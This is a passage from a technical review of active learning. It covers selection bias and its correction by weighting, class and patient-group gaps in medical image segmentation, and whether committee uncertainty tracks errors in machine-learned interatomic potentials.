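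Later work suggests that the skew can help simple models too. In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) used one model to select images and then trained a logistic regression on them. Training on a skewed selection without full correction often gave a lower test error than weighting it to match the population, and some selected subsets gave a lower error than the full set of 34,345 images. In their theory, a surplus of informative cases makes the loss rise more steeply around its minimum, so the model's parameters can be estimated more precisely. Weighting the data back to the population's proportions removes this advantage.

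This is compatible with the straight-line result, because Farquhar and colleagues were fitting a line to data that no line could fit, so the best line depended on where the points lay. If a line did describe the data everywhere, a skewed choice of points would still lead to the right one. But Kolossov and colleagues don't recommend always choosing the hardest cases. In some settings with many features, easier cases worked better, and choosing only the hardest led to large failures.

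### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

Correcting the skew starts with selecting cases at random, with known but unequal probabilities. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) describes a program that receives cases one at a time. For each case it computes a probability p, requests the label with that probability, and gives any label it receives a weight of 1/p.

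Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans are borderline and 900 are clear. The program selects every borderline scan for labeling (p = 1) and one in ten of the clear ones (p = 0.1), so the hospital pays for about 190 labels. Each borderline scan then counts once and each of the roughly 90 clear ones counts ten times, which restores the original ratio of 100 to 900.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p never falls below some fixed minimum, the program eventually finds the best available classifier. Ordinary uncertainty sampling lacks this guarantee in the four-group example. Their main version sets p according to how much the remaining plausible classifiers disagree about a case. In a test on 2,000 images of the digits 3 and 5, it did about as well as a classifier trained on all the labels while requesting fewer than a third of them. A simpler version, with ten decision trees and a minimum p of 0.1,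 needed 65.6% of the labels. Both figures compare the method with a learner that had every label, not with a random baseline.

Most applications use a pool, and there the weight 1/p isn't quite right, because each selected case leaves the pool and changes the chances of the rest. Farquhar and colleagues derived a weight for this situation, called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator):

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 )

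N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, m is the position of this label in the order of selection, and q is the rule's probability of picking this case at that point. Before the m-th pick, N − m + 1 cases remain, so random choice would give each a probability of 1/(N − m + 1). The last part of the formula compares q with that probability.

For the first pick (m = 1) from a pool of N = 100 scans with a budget of M = 10 labels, the fraction (N − M)/(N − m) is 90/99, or about 0.909. If the rule picked the scan with a probability of 0.05, then 1/(100 × 0.05) is 0.2, and the weight is 1 + 0.909 × (0.2 − 1), or about 0.27.

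| Probability of selection, q | Compared with random choice | Weight, v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 times as likely | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | equally likely | 1 |
| 0.002 | one fifth as likely | 4.6 |

The weights average 1 over many repetitions, and they all equal exactly 1 if the rule chooses at random or the hospital labels the whole pool. If a model hasn't trained on the selected cases, its weighted loss on them equals, on average, its loss on the population. LURE is therefore also useful for test results, where *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found that its bias was about zero.

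### Cases with no chance of selection

No weight can make up for a case that the rule will never select. The estimate then leaves out that case's loss altogether.

In the example of the four groups, a threshold in the middle of group 3 has a true error of 5%, and every mistake is in group 2. If the rule never selects anything from group 2, the weighted estimate of the error is 0%. With the better threshold, the mistakes are in group 3, where people do label cases, so the weighted estimate is correct at 2.5%. An engineer who trusted the weighted estimates would therefore choose the worse threshold.

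Farquhar and colleagues suggest two corrections. The first turns the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring cases are more likely to enter the training set but every case has some chance. The second usually picks the highest-scoring case but occasionally picks one completely at random.

Suppose the hospital uses 10% of its 1,000 labels on randomly chosen scans. Those 100 scans would include about five from group 2, each with a weight of roughly 10, and the chance of including none would be less than 1%. But 100 random scans would usually miss a much rarer type of tumor. The weights are correct on average over many repetitions, which doesn't help much when the hospital selects scans only once. Finding very rare cases usually requires a deliberate search, as in OpenAI's work on harmful posts.

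### What the weights cost

Critics reply that the correction introduces another problem, because a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the result and increase its variance. Beygelzimer and colleagues themselves call controlling this variance the biggest challenge, and *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) lists it as a remaining difference between a weighted selection and a random one.

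For example, suppose a hospital pays for labels on 10 of 100 scans, and each pick has a 10% chance of being random and otherwise goes to the top-scoring scan. The top-scoring scan then has a 90.1% chance of being picked first, and every other scan has a 0.1% chance. The LURE weight for the first pick is 0.10 if it is the top-scoring scan and 9.2 if it is any other. On average, about one of the ten labels will come from a random pick. When one does, the nine labels the model chose count for less than one ordinary label in total and the random one counts for more than nine, so the hospital's estimate depends almost entirely on one label. About 35% of the time, none of the ten picks would be random.

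Less extreme probabilities reduce the problem, and well-chosen ones can remove it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if each case's chance of selection is proportional to its loss, the weighted estimate equals the pool's average loss exactly, however few labels there are. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the losses before collecting the labels. But in their digits experiment, a randomized version of BALD came close enough that the weighted estimate varied no more than the unweighted one, and sometimes less.

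A more basic objection is that most selection rules don't produce usable probabilities. The hospital in the first example sends the 250 highest-scoring scans to its radiologists, so each scan's chance of selection in that round is either 1 or 0. Farquhar and colleagues point out that many scores are noisy enough to make the choice partly random, but calculating the weights requires the actual probabilities, and few projects would have recorded them. Of the 15 widely cited papers they examined on active learning with images and neural networks, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) still describes the bias as poorly addressed and warns of complications when engineers reweight data for neural networks.

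The neural network results are also harder to explain than the account of two offsetting biases suggests. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested that account with a network that averages the predictions of its shallow and deep versions. The network favors the shallow versions when there is little data, so it overfits less. If overfitting makes the skew useful, correcting the skew should help this network, as it helped the straight line.

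On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, the network overfit less than a standard alternative, and LURE removed the bias from estimates of its loss. But in the main results, training with the LURE weights left test performance essentially unchanged. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights add about as much error through variance as they remove through bias. They also argue that the two biases can't cancel, because overfitting is a form of variance, and variance always adds to a model's expected error.

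Their experiment is less decisive than it could be. The paper mostly describes the selection bias as larger than the overfitting bias, but one passage describes it as smaller. If that passage is right, the original account would also predict little benefit from correction. Both explanations imply that correcting with weights is risky when training a neural network on a small set of selected labels.

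In *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) propose adding a term to the training objective for how probable the model's own selections were, instead of reweighting labels. After 100 labels chosen by entropy, this raised average accuracy by 6% when the model picked one case at a time and by 10.5% when it picked ten at a time. On handwritten digits, with the ten highest-scoring images selected in each round, accuracy rose from 48% to 64%.

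The gains are large, but they may not come from correcting the skew. With entropy as the score, the added term rewards the model for staying uncertain about cases whose labels it has already seen, which could by itself reduce overfitting. The main experiments also compare only two ways of training on selected data, so they don't show whether the corrected model does better than one trained on labels for 100 randomly chosen cases.

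## Clinical imaging: are disease types and patients left out?

Critics say uncertainty sampling overlooks whole groups of cases, which in a hospital could mean a rare disease or a particular kind of patient. Trials on medical images support part of this worry. When a model picks the first images to label, it can skip entire classes, and a trained model often picks many near copies of one difficult image. Small organs can also be missed, but random selection tends to miss them too. The clearest evidence that selection can under-represent a group of patients comes from artificial brain scans.

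All of these trials simulate labeling by hiding existing labels.

### The first batch

A model that chooses its first images for labeling has no labels to learn from. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. *Making Your First Choice* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2022) studied it on three public collections: 89,996 images of colorectal cancer tissue, 34,581 abdominal CT slices and 11,959 microscope images of blood cells. The classes are types of tissue, organ and cell, so the results only hint at what would happen to rare diseases. The table shows how many classes appeared among the first images each method picked.

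| First selection | Random | Entropy | Margin | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tissue images (9 types) | 8.6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 69 CT slices (11 organs) | 10.8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 23 blood cell images (8 types) | 7.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The random-choice numbers are averages over 100 runs. Random choice drew from the same pools and found nearly every class, so the selection rules caused these gaps. This probably happened because an untrained network gives similar scores to images that look alike, which lets one or two tissue types fill the top of the ranking.

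Larger first batches did not always solve the problem. Entropy still missed at least one type of tissue when it picked 499 images, and both entropy and BALD missed at least one organ when they picked 345 CT slices. Chen and colleagues single out two classes as neglected, mucus and mucosa (the lining of the colon), but they tested a different kind of method, which selects images unlike the labeled ones and does not measure the classifier's uncertainty. That method largely missed both classes even when it picked 45% of the pool.

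The gaps made the resulting models worse. Chen and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores an image in a class higher than one outside it. With 899 tissue images, a model trained on randomly selected images reached 97.6%, and one trained on images selected by entropy reached 87.5%. When the researchers used the true labels to select equal numbers from each class by entropy, AUC rose to 95.2%, so class imbalance explains most of the loss.

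In practice nobody knows the classes in advance, so Chen and colleagues also developed a way to choose the first images without any labels. They trained a network to tell the images apart, sorted them into 30 clusters, and took the same number of typical images from each. With 0.1% of each collection labeled, this beat random choice by 1.8 percentage points on tissue, 2.6 on CT slices and 5.2 on blood cells.

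A poor starting set can also hurt results for several rounds. In another experiment, models began with 20 labeled images and received 10 more per round until they had 50. Starting sets that gave better results at 20 images usually still did at 50, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.92 depending on how the later images were picked.

Most projects begin with a random batch, which avoids the worst of this. The cold-start results are a good reason to keep doing so, but we can't infer much from them about what a model will miss after some training.

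### Nearly identical slices

Much of medical imaging is segmentation, which means marking which parts of an image belong to an organ or tumor. A 3D scan is a stack of slices, and neighboring slices show almost the same anatomy. If a model is uncertain where the prostate ends on one slice, it will usually be uncertain on the next few. All of these slices get high uncertainty scores, which stay high until the engineers retrain the model. A radiologist may therefore outline the same piece of prostate five times in one batch, although retraining on the first outline would have removed most of the model's uncertainty about the other four.

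*Active learning for medical image segmentation with stochastic batches* (Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert, 2023) tested active learning in a simulation with 1,020 MRI slices from 35 patients, about 29 per patient. The model started with ten random slices, and ten more were added each round. One batch selected by entropy contained several nearly identical slices and at least four from the same patient.

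They found a way to reduce the repetition with little extra computation. At the start of each round, a program shuffles the remaining slices into random groups of ten. It averages the entropy within each group, and the annotator labels the group with the highest average. The first round has 101 groups. Because each group is a random sample of the pool, it rarely contains many neighboring slices.

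The usual measure of success in segmentation is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (size of the overlap) / (size of the model's region + size of the true region)

The Dice score is 0 if the two regions don't overlap and 1, or 100%, if they match exactly. The table gives the average score over all rounds for the prostate and for the two parts of the hippocampus, a brain structure that Gaillochet and colleagues studied in scans from another 200 patients.

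| Selection | Prostate | Front of hippocampus | Rear of hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.8% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest entropy | 67.0% | 78.2% | 74.7% |
| Random group with highest entropy | 71.3% | 79.3% | 76.2% |

Picking whole groups improved on ordinary entropy in all three columns. Ordinary entropy did worse than random choice in two of them, and picking groups beat random choice in one of those two. The prostate scores had standard deviations of around 16 points across rounds and starting samples, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Both versions of entropy drew from the same slices, so it is fairly clear that scoring slices one by one caused the repetition.

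### Small organs and a stronger random baseline

Most of the volume of a body scan is background, some of it air, so random choice puts many of its labels where there is nothing to outline. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes random choice too easy to beat. They compared five uncertainty methods with plain random choice and with a stronger version, which I call targeted random choice.

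It selects small 3D blocks for annotators to label instead of whole scans, and places one third of them anywhere in the scan. For each of the others, it picks a type of structure at random and places the block on that structure or its border. A small gland therefore gets about as many blocks as the liver.

In the simulation, the program uses the hidden labels to find the structures, whereas in a hospital a person would have to scroll through the scan to find the organ first. Lüth and colleagues consider this realistic, because outlining an organ takes far more work than finding it. Targeted random choice is hard to beat because it combines the variety of random choice with a person's knowledge of anatomy, which an uncertainty score lacks.

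The study covered four datasets with three labeling budgets each, in more than 7,500 training runs. The table gives final Dice scores for two of the datasets, AMOS (15 abdominal organs) and KiTS (kidneys with tumors and cysts). "Entropy plus noise" adds randomness to the entropy scores so that the selected blocks are more varied.

| Selection | AMOS, 200 blocks | AMOS, 2,500 blocks | KiTS, 200 blocks | KiTS, 2,500 blocks |
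|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 36.4% | 75.5% | 39.2% | 55.1% |
| Highest entropy | 39.2% | 80.8% | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| Entropy plus noise | 50.0% | 80.5% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Targeted random | 71.1% | 83.8% | 46.8% | 55.9% |

On AMOS, the models sometimes failed completely (a Dice score of 0) on the adrenal glands, two small organs above the kidneys. Both entropy methods selected less adrenal tissue than targeted random choice did. Plain random choice also selected too little and scored 0, so the trial doesn't show that uncertainty made the shortage worse than chance would have, even though the result resembles the failure critics predict. The glands' small size is enough to explain why plain random choice failed, but Lüth and colleagues think the uncertainty methods failed because they kept selecting similar blocks from a few other organs.

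A bad start can't fully explain the gap either, because every organ appeared in at least two blocks of the first batch. The adrenal glands also can't fully explain it. They are two of the 15 organs, so they can lower the average by at most 13 points, and entropy was 32 points behind targeted random choice with 200 blocks.

Repetition probably explains some of the rest. Lüth and colleagues reran the 2,500-block AMOS experiment with different batch sizes. Entropy reached 72.0% with batches twice the usual size, 80.8% with the usual size and 83.1% with half the usual size. Plain random choice stayed between 74% and 76% throughout, so entropy did worse than plain random choice when batches were large. With small batches, it came within a point of targeted random choice. Smaller batches require more computing, since halving the batch size roughly doubles the number of times the engineers retrain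 the model.

The skew helped on KiTS. Targeted random choice drew most of its blocks from around the kidneys, and the resulting models wrongly marked kidney tissue and tumors in other parts of the body. The uncertainty methods selected the confusing background areas where such mistakes occur. With 2,500 blocks, or 2% of the volume, entropy reached 68.7%, compared with 70.5% for a model trained for just as long on all the labels.

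Across all four datasets, each uncertainty method beat plain random choice far more often than it lost. Only entropy beat targeted random choice more often than it lost, and the difference was small. Lüth and colleagues conclude that a better form of random choice may be enough for many practical projects.

### Trials in which selection saved labels

Earlier studies had reported larger savings, but against weaker baselines. *MedAL* (Smailagic, Noh and colleagues, 2018) combined uncertainty with variety by shortlisting the images with the highest entropy and picking those that differed most from the images already labeled. The table gives the number of labels each method needed to reach a given accuracy in the paper's simulations.

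| Images | Target accuracy | MedAL | Uncertainty sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, for diabetic eye disease | 80% | 425 | 625 | 700 |
| Breast tissue, four classes | 82% | 230 | 250 | 255 |
| Skin lesions | 69% | 460 | 570 | 640 |

On the retinal images, MedAL needed 39% fewer labels than random choice, while uncertainty sampling alone needed 11% fewer. The savings on breast tissue were much smaller, and the test set had only 80 images. The skin result is hard to interpret because 80% of the images in that dataset are benign. If the test images have the same mix, a program that called every lesion benign would be right 80% of the time, above the 69% target.

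Smailagic and colleagues also used variety to choose the first batch. A model trained on it got 65.2% of retinal test images right, compared with 57.9% after a random first batch, and accuracy was 5 to 7 points higher on the other two datasets. A varied first batch also beat a random one in the later cold-start work. Smailagic and colleagues' results are about accuracy and don't show whether the selected images under-represented any class.

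The strongest recent success comes from the group behind nnActive. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026), in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, modified entropy to fix the two faults they had seen, missing organs and repetitive blocks. For two thirds of each batch, the new method makes a separate ranking for each class, using

score for class c = (predicted probability of class c) × (entropy)

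The method then takes equal numbers of blocks from the top of each ranking and uses ordinary entropy to choose the rest of the batch. It also adds noise to the scores, a lot in early rounds and very little by the end.

In simulations covering 24 combinations of dataset, budget and block size, this was the only uncertainty method that beat targeted random choice on average. Targeted random choice was still significantly better in about 20% of comparisons, nearly all of them on AMOS with few labels, where the adrenal glands were again the main problem. With 200 blocks and 15 organs, even an equal split gives each organ only about 13 blocks. Separate rankings also depend on what the model can already recognize. If it confidently mistakes an adrenal gland for background, both factors in the score are close to zero, so the gland is unlikely to be chosen for labeling, like any other region the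 model misses.

Lüth and colleagues then tried the method on four datasets they had not used to develop it, with all settings fixed by rules they had written down beforehand. The final Dice scores were:

| Selection | Liver and liver tumors | Abdominal organs | Dental structures | Breast tumors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 52.4% | 78.0% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Targeted random | 50.1% | 78.3% | 68.6% | 45.1% |
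| Highest entropy | 65.4% | 79.0% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| New method | 65.8% | 78.4% | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| All labels | 77.3% | 80.7% | 72.6% | 71.0% |

The new method never did significantly worse than either form of random choice, and it did significantly better in more than half of the comparisons. This is good evidence that selecting by uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed for 3D scans. But ordinary entropy did about as well on three of the four datasets, so the modifications mattered less here than on the original benchmark. They may help mainly in cases where ordinary entropy fails badly.

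### Groups of patients

A dataset can include every organ and disease and still contain too few patients of one sex or race. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of heart, prostate and skin images in which models trained on racially unbalanced data worked less well for some patients. Active learning didn't cause those imbalances, but it could worsen them if a model's uncertainty is systematically lower for one group.

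To test this, Danaee and colleagues generated 312 artificial brain scans. In half, they deformed the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain, which made it harder to outline. The other half had only ordinary variation in anatomy. The two halves stand in for two groups of patients, one with scans that are harder for the model to outline.

They first trained models without active selection to see how much the mix of groups matters. A model trained on 126 scans from the easier group had a Dice score of 0.93 on that group and 0.75 on the harder one. A model trained on 126 scans from the harder group scored 0.88 on the easier group and 0.89 on the harder one. Training on scans from the harder group therefore led to more equal performance across the two groups.

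Random choice moved the training set toward an even split, as expected, but ordinary whole-image entropy kept adding more scans from the easier group and too few from the harder one. This happened whether the first ten scans were evenly split or mostly from one group. Random choice drew from the same pool, so the selection rule caused the skew.

Danaee and colleagues suggest that the caudate is too small a part of the image to have much influence on the total. Entropy over the whole brain may mostly reflect the size of structures and other variation unrelated to the caudate. When they averaged entropy only over the area around the predicted caudate, the skew reversed, and the model selected more scans from the harder group. So which group had the higher uncertainty scores depended on which part of the image the researchers measured.

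The final version also gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently handles worse. With the stronger deformation, it reduced the gap in Dice scores between the groups to about 0.02, from about 0.07 with ordinary entropy. Random selection often had the best overall Dice score but left a larger gap than either version that focused on the caudate.

The trial shows that uncertainty sampling can under-represent the group that most needs labels. It doesn't show how often this happens to real patients, and no trial appears to have demonstrated the problem on real patients' scans. Danaee and colleagues explain that such a trial would be difficult because it would need a dataset with a known difference between groups and reference outlines that are equally accurate for both. Their weighting also requires knowing which group each labeled patient belongs to.

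Uncertainty sampling can also help under-represented groups. Danaee and colleagues describe a simulated fraud-detection study by Weerts and colleagues (2023), in which it explored these groups and reduced the difference in false alarms between groups. Whether selection helps or harms a group seems to depend on whether the model's uncertainty reflects its poor performance on that group.

### Scans on which specialists disagree

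When specialists disagree about a scan, the model's doubt may be irreducible, and uncertainty sampling can keep selecting scans like it.

For example, suppose that on borderline scans one radiologist in three disagrees with the majority. If borderline scans make up 5% of the pool, 1,000 randomly chosen scans will include about 50 of them, and about 17 of their labels will contradict the majority view. If uncertainty sampling raises the share to 40%, about 133 labels will. Having three radiologists read each borderline scan and vote would reduce the rate of contradictory labels only from 33% to 26%, and would require three times as many readings of those scans.

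The simulations above can't measure this problem because they use a single stored answer for each image. In a live project, different radiologists would give different answers. The simulated results may therefore be too favorable to uncertainty sampling, which selects more borderline cases than random choice does.

In segmentation, the uncertain areas are often the borders of a structure. On the hippocampus scans in nnActive, the hardest part was finding the border between the front and rear sections, and methods that concentrated on borders did well. If another specialist would have drawn that border differently from the stored outlines, some of the measured improvement comes from learning the habits of whoever drew those outlines.

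### What a label costs

Difficult images may also take longer to label, so a method that needs 30% fewer labels may save much less than 30% of a doctor's time. Smailagic and colleagues were recording how long a doctor took to label each image and planned to check whether their method picked the ones that took longer, but in 2018 they reported only the number of images labeled.

nnActive used an indirect measure, the number of labeled voxels (3D pixels) that belong to an organ or tumor, since background takes almost no effort to label. Lüth and colleagues fitted this curve to each method's results:

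Dice = D_all − (D_all − D_start) × e^(−γ(t − t₀))

D_all is the score with every label, D_start is the score after the first batch, and t is the share of all organ and tumor voxels that people have labeled, starting from t₀. A higher γ means the score rises faster for the same amount of labeling. Closing half the gap between D_start and D_all requires labeling an additional 0.69/γ share of the voxels.

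On KiTS with 1,000 blocks, γ was 9.7 for entropy plus noise, 6.2 for ordinary entropy and 1.25 for targeted random choice. Closing half the gap would therefore take about 7%, 11% and 55% of the organ and tumor voxels, respectively. Ordinary entropy had the highest final Dice score, 65.4% against 58.7% for entropy plus noise, but it needed more outlining. A hospital that pays for outlining by the hour might reasonably prefer entropy plus noise, even though it scores lower for the same number of blocks.

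The number of voxels is only a rough guide to labeling time, because a large, smooth liver contains far more voxels than a small, irregular tumor but may not take longer to outline. Lüth and colleagues suggest counting clicks instead. According to Danaee and colleagues, Atzeni and colleagues (2022) select regions of tissue images by the expected gain in Dice score per unit length of outline.

### Images from future visits

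Simulations can also give a model access to images that a real project wouldn't have yet. Fowler, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Trial Active Learning*, used 78,189 retinal scans from two completed trials of treatments for diabetic eye disease. Patients averaged 16.6 visits over about two years. The researchers ran six standard selection methods for 20 rounds, matching the rounds to the order of visits. All six methods relied heavily on scans from future visits until the later rounds.

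At the first visit, about 94% of an average patient's visits are still to come, so even random selection from the full dataset would pick mostly future scans. The skew arises because the pool contains the whole trial from the start.

Treatment changes the eye between visits, so early scans don't represent later ones. Fowler and colleagues point out that the earlier medical studies they reviewed had all tested active learning on completed datasets and treated the images as independent. They instead released the scans in order of visit, so the model could select only from what doctors would have had at the time. Selecting this way worked better than selecting from the whole dataset, both on a fixed test set and on one that changed with each visit. However, the experiment was still a replay of finished trials, in which doctors had collected every scan without any influence from the model.

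## Scientific data: does a model's uncertainty track its errors?

Uncertainty sampling assumes that a model makes its biggest mistakes where it is least sure. This is hard to check on medical scans, because specialists disagree about the right answer. It is easier in computational chemistry, where labels come from calculations that give practically the same answer every time. Chemists have compared uncertainty with error directly and often found only a weak link. Even so, labeling the examples a model is least sure about can remove its worst mistakes, sometimes without lowering its average error.

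### Labels that come from a calculation

To simulate a liquid or a crystal, a computer calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, gives accurate forces but is slow. An interatomic potential is a much faster model, often a neural network, that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, called a structure, and the force on each atom. Labeling a structure means running DFT on it.

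An ordinary simulation mostly revisits the same common structures, so labeling all of them would be mostly wasted effort. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviewed more than seventy studies and found that active learning often cut the number of DFT calculations by a factor of ten or more for potentials built for one material. In one case, 39 calculations were enough to train a model of silver iodide that reproduced the sudden jump in the mobility of its silver atoms around 420 K.

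Most of these savings are measured against running DFT throughout a simulation, which is a weak baseline. Chepkasov and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random selection.

### Four ways to build a training set for water

Stolte, Daru and colleagues (2024), in *Random sampling versus active learning algorithms for machine learning potentials*, made that comparison for liquid water. They simulated 128 water molecules at 300 K with DFT for about 335 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). They kept 667 structures from the first 20 picoseconds as a test set and drew a pool of about 10,000 candidate snapshots from the remaining time. The simulation included quantum effects on the atomic nuclei, so the molecules stretched and bent more than they would in a classical simulation, and the models had a wide range of shapes to learn.

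The researchers built training sets in four ways, adding ten structures at a time until they had 500.

| Method | Source of new structures | How they chose | Starting structures | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DFT simulation | At random | 10 | 10 |
| Active, fixed pool | DFT simulation | Largest disagreement | 10 | 10 |
| Active, generated pool, small start | Simulations run by the current model | Largest disagreement | 10 | 5 |
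| Active, generated pool, large start | Simulations run by the current model | Largest disagreement | 100 | 5 |

Each model was a committee of eight neural networks with different random starting weights. For every atom, the researchers measured how far the eight predicted forces lay from their average:

disagreement = √[ (1/8) Σᵢ |Fᵢ − F̄|² ]

Fᵢ is the force that network i predicts, and F̄ is the average of the eight predictions. A structure's score was the largest disagreement on any of its 384 atoms, so one badly bent molecule could put a structure at the top of the ranking.

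Choosing structures at random gave slightly smaller test errors than active selection from the same pool. Both methods had small errors, roughly 0.3 meV per atom for energies and 35 meV/Å for forces (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Both started from the same sets of ten structures, so a poor start can't explain the difference.

Active selection reduced its target, the largest committee disagreement within each test structure, faster than random selection did, but it did not reduce the errors faster. Across the atoms in the test set, the correlation between committee disagreement and true force error was only 0.31.

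The selected structures contained more distorted molecules and had a wider range of energies and forces than the random ones. Both sets came from the same pool, so the selection rule caused this skew. The test structures were mostly ordinary, with molecules close to their resting shape. A network trained on the selected data had to fit a wider range of structures and fitted the ordinary ones slightly less well.

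The skew also shifted the predicted energies. A force is the slope of the energy, so adding a constant to every energy doesn't change the forces. A model that predicts every energy 1 meV too high has an energy error of 1 meV, but this shift wouldn't affect a simulation. Stolte and colleagues therefore also used measures that ignore such shifts, including the correlation between predicted and true energies. Random selection still did slightly better, so the shift explains only part of its advantage.

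### Better test errors, similar simulations

The researchers then used the finished models for their intended purpose, simulating water. They counted how often pairs of atoms lay at each distance from each other, and compared the resulting curve with the one from the DFT simulation:

score = 1 − ∫ |g_DFT − g_model| dr / ( ∫ g_DFT dr + ∫ g_model dr )

Here g is the relative number of pairs at distance r, and identical curves score 1. Beyond about 200 structures, extra labels made no significant difference with any of the four methods, and all produced accurate curves. Some models had more than twice the energy error of others but simulated water equally well.

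With only 50 structures, active selection had an advantage. The models trained on randomly chosen structures produced a small false peak at short distances between oxygen atoms, where water molecules should repel each other. The random samples contained too few close encounters for the networks to learn this repulsion, while the actively selected samples contained enough. With 500 structures, the random samples also contained enough.

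*A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* appears to cite this study as a case in which distorted structures compromised a model in the physically relevant region. This overstates the results, since errors on ordinary structures rose only a little and the simulations were about as good as those from random choice.

Water is also a favorable case for random sampling. Each structure contains 128 molecules, so 50 structures provide 6,400 examples of a water molecule in its surroundings. Stolte and colleagues tested only one temperature and density. They expect random sampling to do equally well on other uniform liquids and solids, but worse on surfaces, phase changes and molecules that can rearrange, where a simulation may stay in one region and never reach the others.

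The committee approach has worked across a wider range of conditions. The water model in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* (2020) needed 814 reference calculations. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, it described liquid water, several kinds of ice and the surface between water and air.

### When the model generates its own pool

Long DFT simulations often take too much computing time, in which case the model has to generate the structures as well as choose among them. In the two generated-pool methods, the researchers used the current model to run five simulations of water, which gave about 10,000 structures per round. They ran DFT on the ten structures with the largest committee disagreement, retrained the committee and started new simulations.

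A model trained on ten structures is poor, and its errors pushed the simulated molecules into shapes that real water rarely or never takes. In one of the five runs, the selected structures no longer resembled liquid water. The DFT calculations did not converge, and the researchers stopped the run. The other four runs finished, but their models simulated water slightly worse on average than those from the other methods. These problems did not occur when the runs started with 100 structures.

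The experiment doesn't show how much of the drift came from the selection rule. The researchers did not try random selection from the generated pools, and a bad simulation would leave any rule with unrealistic structures to choose from. Picking the largest disagreements probably made the drift worse, because the networks are likely to disagree most about the strangest structures. But the quality of the starting model clearly mattered, since the same rule worked well with a larger starting dataset.

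This setup was also deliberately harsh, because Stolte and colleagues took structures from the whole of each simulation without checking whether they were realistic. They note that researchers often use uncertain structures only from early in a simulation, before it has drifted far.

In other studies, chemists have steered simulations toward uncertain structures. A chemical reaction may never occur in an ordinary simulation, because the atoms rarely have enough energy to cross the energy barrier. *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (2023) adds a force that pushes the atoms toward regions where the model is unsure, and reports that this captures both rare events and regions where the model's predictions are unreliable. Chepkasov and colleagues report results from a similar method for acetylacetone, a small molecule in which a proton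 can jump between two oxygen atoms. A steered simulation at 350 K produced 90 jumps in half a nanosecond, while an ordinary one at the same temperature produced none.

The review also describes a way to select uncertain structures while avoiding physically implausible ones. Kang and colleagues tested potentials for 112 materials and found very small average errors, but for roughly 9% of the materials, the potentials were badly wrong about rare events. One model missed a type of defect that forms spontaneously in copper iodide, and another predicted a stable arrangement that doesn't exist. The researchers then selected structures with high uncertainty but penalized those with implausibly high predicted energies. About 300 more DFT calculations eliminated both errors.

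These faults resemble the missed groups that critics of uncertainty sampling worry about, because the average error did not reveal them. Here, though, uncertainty helped to find faults that ordinary simulation had missed.

### What a weak correlation means

Other studies have also found that disagreement is loosely related to error. In *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022) trained committees of ten networks on a flexible drug-like molecule at 300 K and tested them at up to 1200 K. Disagreement rose with temperature, as the structures became less like the training data, but it correlated only modestly with the error of individual predictions. Catching nearly all the large errors with few false alarms required a threshold so low that it flagged most of the structures. Using networks with more varied designs increased the disagreement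 but did not make it a better predictor of error.

Annevelink and Viswanathan (2023), in *Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials*, attribute part of this to the test data. If a model has already learned every kind of structure in the test set, its remaining errors are mostly random scatter, which no measure of uncertainty can predict. They found that the sizes of these errors follow a Maxwell distribution. They count an error as high only if it is above the level that about one error in a sample of that size would exceed under this distribution. Only models with very little training data made errors that large.

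The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of its errors can depend heavily on the test data, even when the uncertainty is perfectly accurate. Suppose the uncertainty exactly matches the typical size of the model's force errors on each atom, and the individual errors follow a bell curve centered on zero in each direction. If typical errors are three times as large for half of the atoms as for the other half, the correlation is 0.73. If they are only 25% larger, it is 0.25.

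The 0.31 for water could therefore mean that the committee's uncertainty tracked its errors poorly, or that the test structures were too similar for much difference in error to be detected. It doesn't measure how well the committee would detect a completely unfamiliar structure.

Some studies report stronger correlations, sometimes on more varied data. Chepkasov and colleagues describe work by Shuang and colleagues on defects in metals and alloys, with datasets ranging from boundaries between crystal grains to a ten-element alloy. Disagreement among six pretrained potentials had a rank correlation of 0.88 with energy error and 0.70 with force error. *AiiDA-TrainsPot* (2025) also reports a strong correlation across several rounds of active learning. Its software rescales the disagreement to match observed errors, because the raw values can be too high or too low.

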